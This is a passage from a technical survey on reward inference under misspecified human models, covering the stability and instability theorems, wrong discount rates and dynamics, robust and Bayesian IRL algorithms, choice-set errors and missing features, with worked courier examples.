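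The worst-case policy divergence is the largest gap over all states and all rewards the demonstrator might have:

$$d_{\text{wc}} = \sup_{\theta}\,\sup_{s}\, D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\big).$$

The weighted policy divergence uses only the true reward and averages over the states the demonstrator visits:

$$d_{\text{w}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi^*}\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

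The weighted divergence is never larger than the worst-case divergence and can be much smaller. For example, a model that is wrong only about what couriers do in a flood has a large worst-case divergence, but its weighted divergence is tiny if floods are rare.

### A demonstrator designed to mislead

The instability theorem applies to continuous actions, such as speeds or steering angles. However small a limit we set on the worst-case divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one, some demonstrator within that limit causes a reward error of more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the assumed policy only at the actions the observer recorded.

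For example, suppose each bicycle courier has a favourite speed $\theta$ between 10 and 30 km/h. The observer assumes that a courier's actual speeds follow a bell curve around $\theta$. One courier's record contains ten rides at close to 12 km/h, so the observer infers that $\theta$ is about 12.

Now suppose a courier's favourite speed is 30 km/h and the courier nearly always rides at about that speed, as the model predicts. The courier differs from the model only in having a tiny extra chance of riding within a small fraction of a km/h of one of the ten recorded speeds. The probability density in these narrow intervals can be enormous even though their total probability is negligible. If each interval has probability $m$ and width $m^3$, the density inside it is $1/m^2$. As $m$ shrinks, the density grows without limit while the effect on the divergence goes to zero.

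An observer who knew about these intervals would conclude that a favourite speed of 30 explains the record far better than 12, but one who assumes the bell curve still infers 12. That is an error of 18, and the largest possible error is 20.

This trick is harder to use when there are only a few discrete options. With only two routes, the observer can't miss a large change in the probability of one of them, because that probability is a large part of the policy.

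The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every record and every model that is nearly right. But it is weak evidence about how often inference goes wrong in practice, because the proof constructs the demonstrator to fit an existing record. The courier in the example would almost never produce ten rides at 12 km/h. If the observer recorded ten more rides, their speeds would almost certainly be close to 30 km/h, and the inferred speed would rise to about 21 km/h. With a hundred more rides instead of ten, it would rise to about 28 km/h.

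### Strong log-concavity

The stability theorem considers the average error over the records that the demonstrator would produce. It assumes that $\tilde\pi$ is strongly log-concave in $\theta$, which means that for some constant $c > 0$, and for all states, actions and pairs of rewards,

$$\log\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta') \le \log\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta) + \nabla_\theta \log\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) - \frac{c}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

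If we plot the log-probability of an action against $\theta$, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. It then has at most one peak, and the fit gets clearly worse as we move away from that peak. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, d_{\text{w}}.$$

A choice between chocolate and vanilla illustrates the condition. Let $\theta$ be how much better chocolate is than vanilla, and suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$. If $P$ is the probability of choosing chocolate, the curvature is $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 for a customer who is indifferent, but only 0.09 for one who picks chocolate 90% of the time. It approaches zero as the preference gets stronger, because a customer with a strong preference almost always picks the same flavour. The model is therefore strongly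 log-concave only if we limit how strong a preference can be. If $\theta$ is between −2.20 and 2.20, for example, $c$ is 0.09.

For the customers who choose chocolate 85% of the time when the model predicts 80%, the true $\theta$ is 1.39 and the observer infers 1.73. The squared error is about 0.12, which is below the theorem's upper bound of 0.19.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the demonstrator's actions. The observer's $\tilde\theta$ maximises $L$, so strong log-concavity implies that $L$ falls by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$. This gives

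$$\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le L(\tilde\theta) - L(\theta^*) = d_{\text{w}} - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi^*}\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\tilde\theta)\big)\Big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most $d_{\text{w}}$.

This last step is not valid with limited data, because the observer's $\tilde\theta$ partly fits chance variation in the record and the term after the minus sign is no longer a true KL divergence. The paper's proof still relies on it being one. The bound is therefore safer to read as a limit on the error caused by the wrong model, with sampling error added separately. Even with a perfect model, an observer who has seen only ten customers gets an imprecise estimate.

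The bell-curve model of cycling speeds is also strongly log-concave, so the stability theorem applies to the misleading courier. This does not contradict the instability theorem, in which the demonstrator is chosen after the record is fixed. With many rides from the same courier, the observer would infer a speed very close to 30.

Strong log-concavity can fail even for an ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator, and Hong and colleagues give a counterexample. The ice-cream example shows another way this can happen if customers first choose between a shop that sells both flavours and a kiosk that sells something of average value, and the observer sees only this choice. Chocolate is worth $\theta/2$, vanilla $-\theta/2$ and the kiosk 0. A customer with a strong preference for either flavour values the shop highly, so if 75% of customers choose the shop, $\theta$ could be 2.20 or −2.20. These two values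 fit equally well, but $\theta = 0$, which represents indifference, fits worse, and this is impossible for a log-concave model. Unless the observer also records what customers buy, they could conclude that chocolate lovers prefer vanilla even though the model is exactly right.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues derive corollaries of the stability theorem for two common errors. The demonstrator may have false beliefs about the dynamics, or it may be myopic, discounting future rewards more heavily than the observer assumes. In both cases, the bound on the reward error shrinks to zero as the gap between the demonstrator and the model closes.

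For a Boltzmann demonstrator, we can work out such a bound directly. Suppose the demonstrator's values for its actions differ by at most $\delta$ from the values the observer would calculate for the same reward. The KL divergence is then at most $(\beta\delta)^2/2$, so by the stability theorem the distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ is at most $\beta\delta/\sqrt{c}$. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the two discount rates are $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, then

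$$\delta \le \frac{|\gamma_1 - \gamma_2|}{(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $c = 0.09$, confusing a discount rate of 0.50 with 0.51 can move the inferred reward by at most 0.14. Confusing 0.90 with 0.91 raises that limit to 3.7, which is larger than the whole range of rewards at a single step. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for demonstrators who plan far ahead. The same is true of false beliefs about the dynamics, because their effects build up over many steps.

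Longer plans also make strong log-concavity harder to satisfy, because they involve later choices like the one in the ice-cream shop. Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic about both errors, partly because they allow ambiguous rewards that strong log-concavity rules out.

### Simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments to test how reward error depends on model error. They started with three gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from square to square and slips in an unintended direction 30% of the time. They simulated demonstrators with the kinds of bias covered by the corollaries and varied how strong these biases were.

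The next tests used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. Some demonstrators had a wrong model of the game's physics, and others were policies whose training had stopped partway. These partly trained policies are a useful test because their mistakes don't follow a formula that a researcher chose in advance.

Measuring a policy divergence requires the probability of each action, which researchers can't observe directly in people. For the human data, Hong and colleagues therefore trained a policy to imitate ten people and used it in place of the people's real decision rule.

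In each test, they compared the divergence between the policies with the error in the inferred reward. They report that the results support the theory, because smaller model errors came with smaller reward errors. This is encouraging for ordinary biases, since none of these demonstrators was designed to mislead the observer. The human test is less decisive, because an imitation policy trained on ten people smooths over differences between them and would also remove the kind of narrow spikes that the instability theorem relies on.

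The standard models may be too far from human behaviour for the bound to help. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) compared inference using the correct model of a demonstrator's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$. It used randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

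In one of their examples, a myopic demonstrator moves through a gridworld with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. It looks at most four steps ahead, so it notices only the bottom reward and heads for it. A Boltzmann demonstrator would do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model infers that it isn't. But the demonstrator's behaviour gives no information about the top reward. The stability theorem guarantees little here, because the Boltzmann model predicts very different behaviour whenever the top reward is much larger.

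### The dispute over the assumptions

Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of this analysis. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases. It measures reward error by squared distance, which can be small for rewards that rank policies very differently. Many of its results also depend on strong log-concavity, a condition they call opaque and say is mostly unexamined in the paper.

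In the original paper, Hong and colleagues describe their assumptions as reasonable and offer their experiments as evidence that the relationship holds in practice. They also acknowledge limitations, as Skalse and Abate note, and leave open whether strong log-concavity typically holds.

The first criticism is correct for unrestricted reward functions. Potential shaping doesn't change the likelihood, so the log-probability is flat in some directions. This means no positive $c$ exists, so the theorem doesn't apply. The observer can remove the flat directions by fixing some values in advance or by using a short list of features, as in the ice-cream example, where $\theta$ measures only the difference between the flavours. But this works only if the true reward fits the restricted description.

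Squared distance is a misleading measure of reward error if the scale of the reward has no meaning. For the couriers, assuming $\beta = 2$ when the true value is 1 causes a squared error of 1.21, even though the learned reward ranks all policies correctly.

Squared distance is easier to defend when the scale of the reward has a meaning. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and an agent switches to a policy that looks at least as good under $\tilde\theta$. The true loss is at most $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|$ times the distance between the two policies' expected feature totals. If one unit of reward is worth one euro and the street is really better by two cents, an observer who thinks the courtyard is better by two cents loses only two cents per trip. Yet the STARC distance treats this as the worst possible error, because the ranking is reversed.

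This also explains why the stability theorem is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that tiny changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. To rule out such reversals for the Boltzmann model, they needed both a minimum and a maximum on the strength of preferences. The ice-cream example needs only the maximum, because confusing two very weak, opposite preferences causes only a small squared error.

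The criticism of the log-concavity condition is fair, but the condition is stricter than the proof requires. With unlimited data, it is enough for the average $L(\theta)$ to be strongly concave, even if the log-probabilities of some individual actions are not. For maximum causal entropy (MCE) with known dynamics, no discounting and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the average over complete trajectories is always concave, because the only term that is not linear in the weights is the soft value of the starting state, which is convex and is subtracted. An observer who uses this model therefore only needs to check that $L$ has no flat or nearly flat directions. With the Boltzmann model, concavity is not guaranteed once a plan has more than one step, because the model's values depend on the best later option.

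## Reward inference with the wrong dynamics or discount rate

An observer who assumes the wrong rationality parameter can still infer a reward that ranks every policy correctly, but this is not guaranteed if the observer assumes the wrong discount rate or dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that any error in either, even assuming a discount rate of 0.901 when the true rate is 0.900, can leave the inferred reward at a STARC distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward.

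The theorem on discount rates applies to every behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping. These models include optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy (MCE), and Skalse and Abate expect them to include any model with exponential discounting. The only condition on the environment is that the demonstrator's actions sometimes affect what happens next. The theorem on dynamics applies to every model whose predictions stay the same under redistribution over next states. It holds even if the observer is wrong about only one action in one state.

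Observers rarely know the dynamics or the discount rate exactly. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discount rates vary fairly widely, and an observer often has to estimate the dynamics from limited data.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

Potential shaping moves reward between steps, and the discount rate determines how much reward now is equivalent to a given amount one step later. At a rate of 0.90, a reward of 90 now is worth as much as 100 one step later. At 0.95, 100 one step later is worth 95 now, so 90 now is worth 5 less.

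Skalse and Abate explain the theorem with a three-state example, where an agent can go straight to the last state or visit the middle one on the way. Suppose a courier can ride straight to a customer or stop at a café first. The stop gives the courier a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. A Boltzmann-rational courier with $\beta = 1$ then stops on about 73% of trips.

The courier's discount rate is 0.95, but the observer assumes 0.90. A reward of 1 for reaching the café explains the record. So does a reward of 91 for reaching the café followed by a penalty of 100 for leaving it, because the observer values that penalty at 90 and the stop at 91 − 90 = 1. At the courier's real rate, the penalty counts for 95, so the stop is worth 91 − 95 = −4 under the second reward function. An agent that maximised this function would always ride straight to the customer. This is the only choice,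 and the second reward function reverses the courier's preference, so the STARC distance is 1.

Shaping of size $x$ shifts the value of the stop by $x$ times the difference between the two rates, which here is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the observer assumed 0.949, shaping of size 100 would shift the value by only 0.1, but shaping of size 5,000 would still shift it by 5. Because the theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards, even a tiny error in the rate can cause a large shift.

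An algorithm that prefers small rewards would avoid this particular mistake, but that doesn't help a dispatcher who discounts at 0.90 and wants to use the learned reward. Consider a courier who gains 95 by reaching the café and loses 100 by leaving it, and another who loses 95 by reaching it and gains 100 by leaving. At their own discount rate of 0.95, the stop is worth 0 to both, so both stop on half of their trips. At 0.90, the stop is worth 5 under the first reward function and −5 under the second. The two reward functions are at a STARC distance of 1, so any reward the observer infers from this behaviour must be at least 0.5 from one of them, which is where the theorem's 0.5 comes from.

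### Slightly wrong dynamics

Redistribution causes the same problem when the observer has the wrong probabilities. Suppose a courier can take a road worth 1 or cross a market square worth 0. The square is quiet on 60% of trips and crowded on the rest, and the courier doesn't care which. With $\beta = 1$, the courier crosses the square on about 27% of trips.

The observer believes the square is quiet only half the time. A reward of 0 for crossing it explains the record, but so does a reward of 100 for a quiet square and −100 for a crowded one, since these average 0 at 50/50 odds. At the real 60/40 odds they average 20, so an agent that maximised this reward would always cross the square.

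Restricting the reward function to states doesn't change this, because being in a quiet square and being in a crowded one are different states. If the error in the odds is smaller, the rewards must be larger to cause the same damage, but the theorem allows rewards of any size.

Large errors in the dynamics can do harm even when the rewards are modest. Skalse and Abate describe a grid whose edges wrap around. In one version, every move goes where the agent intends, while in the other, the agent slips diagonally to either side two times in three. One reward function pays 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, steering right earns an average of 1 under both, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so an observer watching a demonstrator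 there can't tell the two functions apart. But on the grid without slipping, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

### What the linear bounds assume

The theorems are compatible with Hong and colleagues' corollaries for the same two errors, despite appearing to contradict them, because the two sets of results allow different rewards. In the corollaries, the bound on the reward error shrinks to zero as the observer's assumptions approach the truth. Skalse and Abate point out that their own proofs need pairs of reward functions that look identical under one discount rate or dynamics and very different under another, and that restricting the set of rewards might remove these pairs.

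One possible restriction is to keep every reward between −1 and 1. In the café example, the observer fits the courier's behaviour exactly, and so gets the value of the stop right at the assumed rate of 0.90. Moving to the real rate of 0.95 changes that value by 0.05 times the reward for leaving the café, so the change is at most 0.05. An agent that follows the inferred reward therefore loses at most 0.05 per trip. In the market square, the same restriction keeps the error in value to at most 0.2, because the rewards for the two outcomes differ by at most 2 and the observer's probabilities are wrong by 0.1. Both bounds shrink in proportion to the observer's error in the discount rate or the probabilities.

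However, limiting the size of the rewards doesn't keep the STARC distance small. One of the two couriers who are indifferent to the café could have rewards of 0.95 and −1, and the other −0.95 and 1. At a rate of 0.90, these rewards would still rank the routes in opposite orders. The stop would be worth only 0.05 or −0.05, but the STARC distance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Ruling out such reversals also requires a minimum strength of preference, as it did for small changes in behaviour.

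Limiting the size of the reward also doesn't make it identifiable. At a discount rate of 0.90, a reward of 0.9 for reaching the café and −1 for leaving it predicts the same behaviour as no reward for either. To choose between them, the observer needs to have fewer unknowns. Suppose the observer knows that the reward for leaving is exactly −1 and has to infer only the reward for reaching the café. Assuming a discount rate of 0.90 instead of 0.95 then changes the inferred reward by 0.05. If the reward for leaving were −100, the same mistake would change it by 5, so the size of the rewards still matters. Strong log-concavity, the condition behind the linear corollaries, already requires a similar restriction on the unknowns, because it fails if different rewards predict the same behaviour.

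More varied data can remove some of the ambiguity without restricting the rewards. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that demonstrations from several environments can narrow down the reward. For example, the observer could also watch the courier in a season when the square was nearly always quiet. A courier with rewards of 100 and −100 would behave very differently in that season, so the observer could rule those rewards out after seeing the courier take the same routes. The observer would still need to know roughly how the seasons differ.

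### Training against an adversary

A mismatch in dynamics often arises because the learner's environment differs from the demonstrator's. For example, an autonomous car might learn from a driver whose car brakes and steers differently. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied how much this mismatch lowers the performance of a maximum causal entropy (MCE) learner, and designed an algorithm to reduce the drop.

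Their learner receives the amount of time the demonstrator spends in each state, with later steps discounted. It doesn't receive the demonstrator's actions, since the action that achieves a goal in one environment may be wrong in another. It looks for the most random policy that spends the same discounted time in each state in its own environment, and for a reward for each state that makes this policy optimal under the MCE model.

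The bound compares this learner with an ideal one whose demonstrations came from the learner's own environment. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest size of the true reward in any state. Let $d_{\text{dyn}}$ be the summed difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities, for whichever state and action makes it largest. It is 0.2 for odds of 60/40 and 50/50. If $J$ is the true return in the learner's environment, then

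$$\left|J(\pi_{\text{ideal}}) - J(\pi_{\text{learned}})\right| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d_{\text{dyn}}.$$

If both learners can match their demonstrations exactly, each earns the same return as its demonstrator, and each demonstrator is optimal in its own environment. The loss is therefore the difference between the best possible returns in the two environments, which can't be large if the dynamics are similar and the rewards are bounded. The bound applies to the copied behaviour, so it can hold even when the inferred reward is wrong. This makes it a guarantee for imitation learning, which is weaker than what preference learning needs.

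Exact matching is also not always possible. If the learner's moves fail more often than the demonstrator's, the learner may be unable to reach the good states as often as the demonstrator did. Viano and colleagues give a condition under which an exact match exists.

In one of their examples, an agent makes a single choice that leads either to a good state, worth 1 at every later step, or to a bad one, worth −1. The demonstrator always aims for the good state but ends up in the bad one 10% of the time because its environment is unreliable. The learner always reaches the state it chooses. To match how often the demonstrator visits each state, a standard MCE learner has to choose the bad state 10% of the time, as though the demonstrator had wanted that.

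With $\gamma = 0.9$, this mistake lowers the return by 1.8 from a best possible 9. The bound allows a loss of 18, which is ten times as large and equals the whole gap between the best and worst policies. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, and the loss in this example does grow in proportion to the mismatch, but it depends less strongly on the discount rate than the bound does.

Their algorithm uses robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case in a set of possible environments instead of relying on a single estimate. During training, an opponent takes control of the agent with some probability, called the opponent's strength, and makes the worst available move. This stands in for an adversary that could perturb the dynamics directly, and it lets the learner train in its own environment. The algorithm repeats four steps:

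1. Propose a reward for each state.
2. Find the policy that earns the most under this reward, plus the usual bonus for randomness, while the opponent tries to make it earn as little as possible.
3. Calculate how often the two of them together visit each state.
4. Lower the reward of states they visit more often than the demonstrator did, and raise the reward of states they visit less often.

When the visits match, the algorithm discards the opponent and keeps the learner's policy. In the example, an opponent of strength 0.1 causes all the failures the learner needs to reproduce, so the learner itself can always choose the good state, which eliminates the loss.

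This result depends on choosing the right strength, and on a mismatch that happens to resemble a hostile opponent. In general, the theory is less favourable. The bound for the robust algorithm is

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\gamma\, d_{\text{dyn}} + 2\times\text{strength}\Big),$$

which is always larger than the standard bound if the strength is positive. In the example, it rises from 18 to 38. Even with no mismatch at all, it would be 20. Viano and colleagues report a better bound for cases in which exact matching is impossible, again with a suitable strength.

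The evidence for the algorithm therefore comes mainly from experiments. Viano and colleagues tested it in four gridworlds with simple rewards and in ObjectWorld, where a neural network has to learn a reward that depends on the distance to coloured objects. They created the mismatch by sending the agent to a random cell with a probability that ranged from 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10% for the learner. They scored the learned policies with the true reward in the learner's environment.

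The standard algorithm did worse as the demonstrator's environment became noisier, while the robust one stayed close to a policy that had access to the true reward. When that environment had little noise, the robust algorithm sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, which Viano and colleagues attribute to robust training being too cautious. They also adapted the approach to a gridworld with continuous states and actions, where it again did better than a standard algorithm.

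The main comparisons use the best of four opponent strengths, which makes the robust algorithm look better than it would in practice, since an observer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which strength is best. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the strength to half of $d_{\text{dyn}}$, based on a rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics. Setting it too low leaves the learner exposed to the mismatch, and setting it too high reduces performance somewhat. The experiments also used only small simulated environments with the same kind of random noise everywhere, so they are limited evidence about how well the algorithm would work on a different car or robot.

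In control engineering, *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to imitation. It combines a method that limits the build-up of copying errors with a controller that compensates for disturbances and model errors. Its guarantees are distributionally robust, meaning that they cover a range of probability distributions around the expected one. The approach learns a policy without inferring a reward, so it can protect copied behaviour from these errors and disturbances but can't reveal what the demonstrator wanted.

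### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

A demonstrator acts on its own beliefs about the dynamics, which may differ from both the true dynamics and the observer's assumptions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), Herman and colleagues therefore proposed jointly estimating the reward, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, and the true dynamics.

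Beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose 90 couriers in 100 take the street and 10 cross a courtyard whose gate is sometimes locked. With $\beta = 1$, the courtyard must seem worse to them than the street by 2.20. If a locked gate reduces a courier's reward by 5, they may think the gate is always open and dislike the courtyard by 2.20, or they may think the gate is locked 44% of the time and not dislike the courtyard at all.

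Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a prior on how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. They work offline, with only recorded data and no access to the environment. Their algorithm looks for the reward and the believed dynamics $\hat P$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\Big[\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\Big],$$

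where $\hat\pi$ is the MCE policy for that reward in the believed dynamics. The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs together explain the demonstrator's actions. The second measures how well the beliefs predict what actually happened next. The number $\lambda$ sets how accurate the observer expects the demonstrator's beliefs to be.

If couriers found the gate locked on 2 of 10 recorded crossings, a high $\lambda$ pulls the believed probability of a locked gate towards 20%. Beliefs then account for 1.00 of the 2.20, and dislike accounts for the remaining 1.20. With a very low $\lambda$, the algorithm can divide the 2.20 between beliefs and dislike in almost any way.

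A high $\lambda$ also makes the learned policy more cautious. Wei and colleagues show that when the beliefs are accurate on the recorded data, a discounted version of the first term becomes approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s_0)\big].$$

The first part is the inferred reward along the demonstrator's recorded trajectories. The second, $\hat V(s_0)$, is the highest return the learner could get in the believed dynamics, including its bonus for randomness. The algorithm therefore aims to give the recorded trajectories a high inferred reward while keeping the learner's best plan from scoring higher. The prior keeps the dynamics accurate where there are recorded data, but elsewhere the algorithm can make them as unfavourable as possible.

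For example, suppose no courier ever took a towpath. The couriers' choices are easier to explain if the towpath leads somewhere bad, so the algorithm tends to learn a model in which it does, and an agent trained in that model avoids the towpath. An adversary would produce much the same effect, but here the effect follows from assuming that the demonstrators were well informed. Other offline methods usually need a specially designed penalty to keep the agent away from unfamiliar states.

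Wei and colleagues also bound the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's returns. The bound multiplies the policy error by a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the dynamics error by a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so accurate dynamics matter most for long plans. It requires the learner and the demonstrator to visit broadly similar states. As defined, the policy error stays above zero for any demonstrator who acts partly at random, even if the learner copies the demonstrator perfectly.

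They first tested the method on a five-by-five grid in which the only reward was in the top-right corner. They scaled the inferred rewards to sum to 1, so the correct value for the corner was 1. The method gave it 0.21 with $\lambda = 0.001$, 0.43 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.41 with $\lambda = 10$. A conventional method that first estimated the dynamics and then held them fixed gave it 0.36. With a low $\lambda$, the believed dynamics included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. The algorithm therefore attributed part of the demonstrator's behaviour to a false belief that the demonstrator could reach the goal faster than was possible.

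They then tested their two algorithms, one general and one simplified for a high $\lambda$, on three simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, with ten expert trajectories and three sets of additional data for each robot. The algorithms outperformed the other methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the remaining setting, which used a running robot, a method with a designed penalty did clearly better. Wei and colleagues think the additional data there covered too little of the expert's behaviour, which made their algorithms too cautious. The general algorithm usually scored higher than the simplified one, but its training was less stable.

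The robot scores measure how well the learned policies perform, so only the small grid tests the inferred reward directly. None of these experiments used human demonstrators with false beliefs, and Wei and colleagues leave suitable priors for biased people to future work. The choice of prior matters a great deal for such people. If couriers don't mind the courtyard but believe its gate is locked 44% of the time, when the real figure is 20%, an observer using a high $\lambda$ will wrongly infer a dislike of 1.20. A low $\lambda$ would allow the correct explanation, but the couriers' choices alone would give the observer no reason to prefer it.

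## Reward inference with the wrong options or missing features

An observer with the right dynamics, discount rate and behavioural model can still infer the wrong reward if it misjudges which options the demonstrator considered or leaves out a feature the demonstrator cares about. More data of the same kind won't correct either mistake, and may make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

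### Options the demonstrator didn't know about

Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 0, 2 and 3 to a courier who has never heard of C. She chooses between A and B as a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 1$, so she takes B about 88% of the time. The observer thinks she knew all three routes, and compares the true rewards with a false version in which B is worth 3 and C is worth 2. Each time she takes B, the odds of the false version grow by a factor of

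$$\frac{e^3/(1+e^2+e^3)}{e^2/(1+e^2+e^3)} = e \approx 2.7.$$

After five trips on B, the odds have grown by a factor of about 148. Trips on A leave them unchanged because both versions give A the same probability. So nothing the courier does can move the observer back towards the truth.

An observer who knew that she considered only A and B would learn how much better B is than A, and nothing about C. If the observer wrongly assumes that she also considered C, but can give each route any value, the mistake affects only the value of C, because in the Boltzmann model the ratio of B trips to A trips depends only on the values of A and B. But if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error spreads to other routes. If C is the only one of the three that follows the river, the observer will conclude that she dislikes rivers and will undervalue other river routes too.

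*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because he notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

### Five kinds of wrong list

Freedman and colleagues call the list of options the choice set. If a demonstrator does something outside the assumed set, the observer can tell that the set is wrong and should fall back on a safe default policy. The remaining errors fall into five classes, which depend on how the assumed and real sets overlap and whether the demonstrator knew the best option in either of them. The table illustrates each class with the three routes and gives the mean regret from the researchers' experiments, which is the true reward an agent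 loses by learning from the assumed set instead of the real one.

| Class | Routes the courier knows | Routes the observer assumes | Mean regret in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A, B, C | B, C | 0.04 |
| A2 | B, C | A, B, C | −0.04 |
| A3 | A, C | B, C | −0.001 |
| B2 | A, B | A, B, C | 0.228 |
| B3 | A, B | B, C | 2.059 |

The experiments used four gridworlds containing lava and a goal, with 24 randomly chosen pairs of sets for each class. A simulated human gave the best demonstration in its own set. The robot then updated its beliefs about the reward, using the set it assumed the human had, and followed the policy that was best on average under those beliefs. Regret can be negative because a wrong set sometimes happens to bring the robot's beliefs closer to the truth than the right set would.

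The median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually made no difference to how well the robot performed. In the A classes, the mean was also close to zero, which a theorem by Freedman and colleagues explains. If the demonstrator would make the same choice from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret. The average regret is therefore exactly zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Individual errors can still do harm, and one pair in A3 had a regret of 1.17. Real errors may also not balance out in this way, for example if people overlook options more often than observers do.

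B3 was by far the most harmful class. Its exact mean regret is unreliable because a single run, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it, but the reason for the harm is clear from the routes. The courier chose B over A, but the observer thinks she chose B over C, so the only preference the observer learns is backwards. In B2, the observer also wrongly thinks she rejected C, but still learns correctly that she prefers B to A.

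In one gridworld, the human had two poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set of options that left out the worse path and included better ones the human didn't have. The chosen path was the longest in this set and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the human wanted long paths and lava.

### Which way to err

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too large a set of options rather than too small a one, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. A set that contains everything the demonstrator considered will include the options they rejected, so the inference can't be entirely backwards.

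However, a large set doesn't help with the courier who has never heard of C. Her case is B2, where the assumed set is already larger than the real one. A large set leads to A2 if the demonstrator knew the best option and to B2 if she didn't, which the observer can't control.

A test of a realistic bias in a fifth gridworld showed the same weakness. People may take "goal" to mean the end of the task, so the human in this test considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot's set of paths also included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The human took a long route through lava to reach the goal, and the robot inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

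A large set of options is therefore a sensible default for an observer who knows nothing about which ones the demonstrator considered, but finding out would be better. Freedman and colleagues propose that robots could ask the person about implausible combinations of options and choices, but leave this to future work.

### Features the observer left out

Suppose couriers care only about noise and take the quieter of two routes 90% of the time, but the observer's model of their reward can depend only on distance. If the quieter route is shorter in half of the choices and longer in the other half, the couriers will take the shorter route half the time, so to this observer they will seem to choose at random.

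A Bayesian observer with a fixed $\beta$ has no way to notice the problem, because the posterior shows which of the available rewards fits best, and not whether any of them fits well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, therefore estimate $\beta$ along with the reward. They describe the demonstrator's goal as a cost, $\theta \cdot \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ lists the feature totals of a trajectory $x$ and $\theta$ lists their weights. The robot updates a joint belief about both unknowns:

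$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta,\beta)\, b(\theta,\beta), \qquad P(x \mid \theta,\beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}.$$

Behaviour reveals only the product of $\beta$ and the weights $\theta$, so the length of $\theta$ is fixed at 1. The value of $\beta$ then measures how well a given $\theta$ explains the behaviour. If the most likely $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, the robot's features may be unable to explain what the person is doing. A low $\beta$ also limits what the robot learns. At $\beta = 0$, every reward predicts the same behaviour, so the robot's beliefs about the reward don't change.

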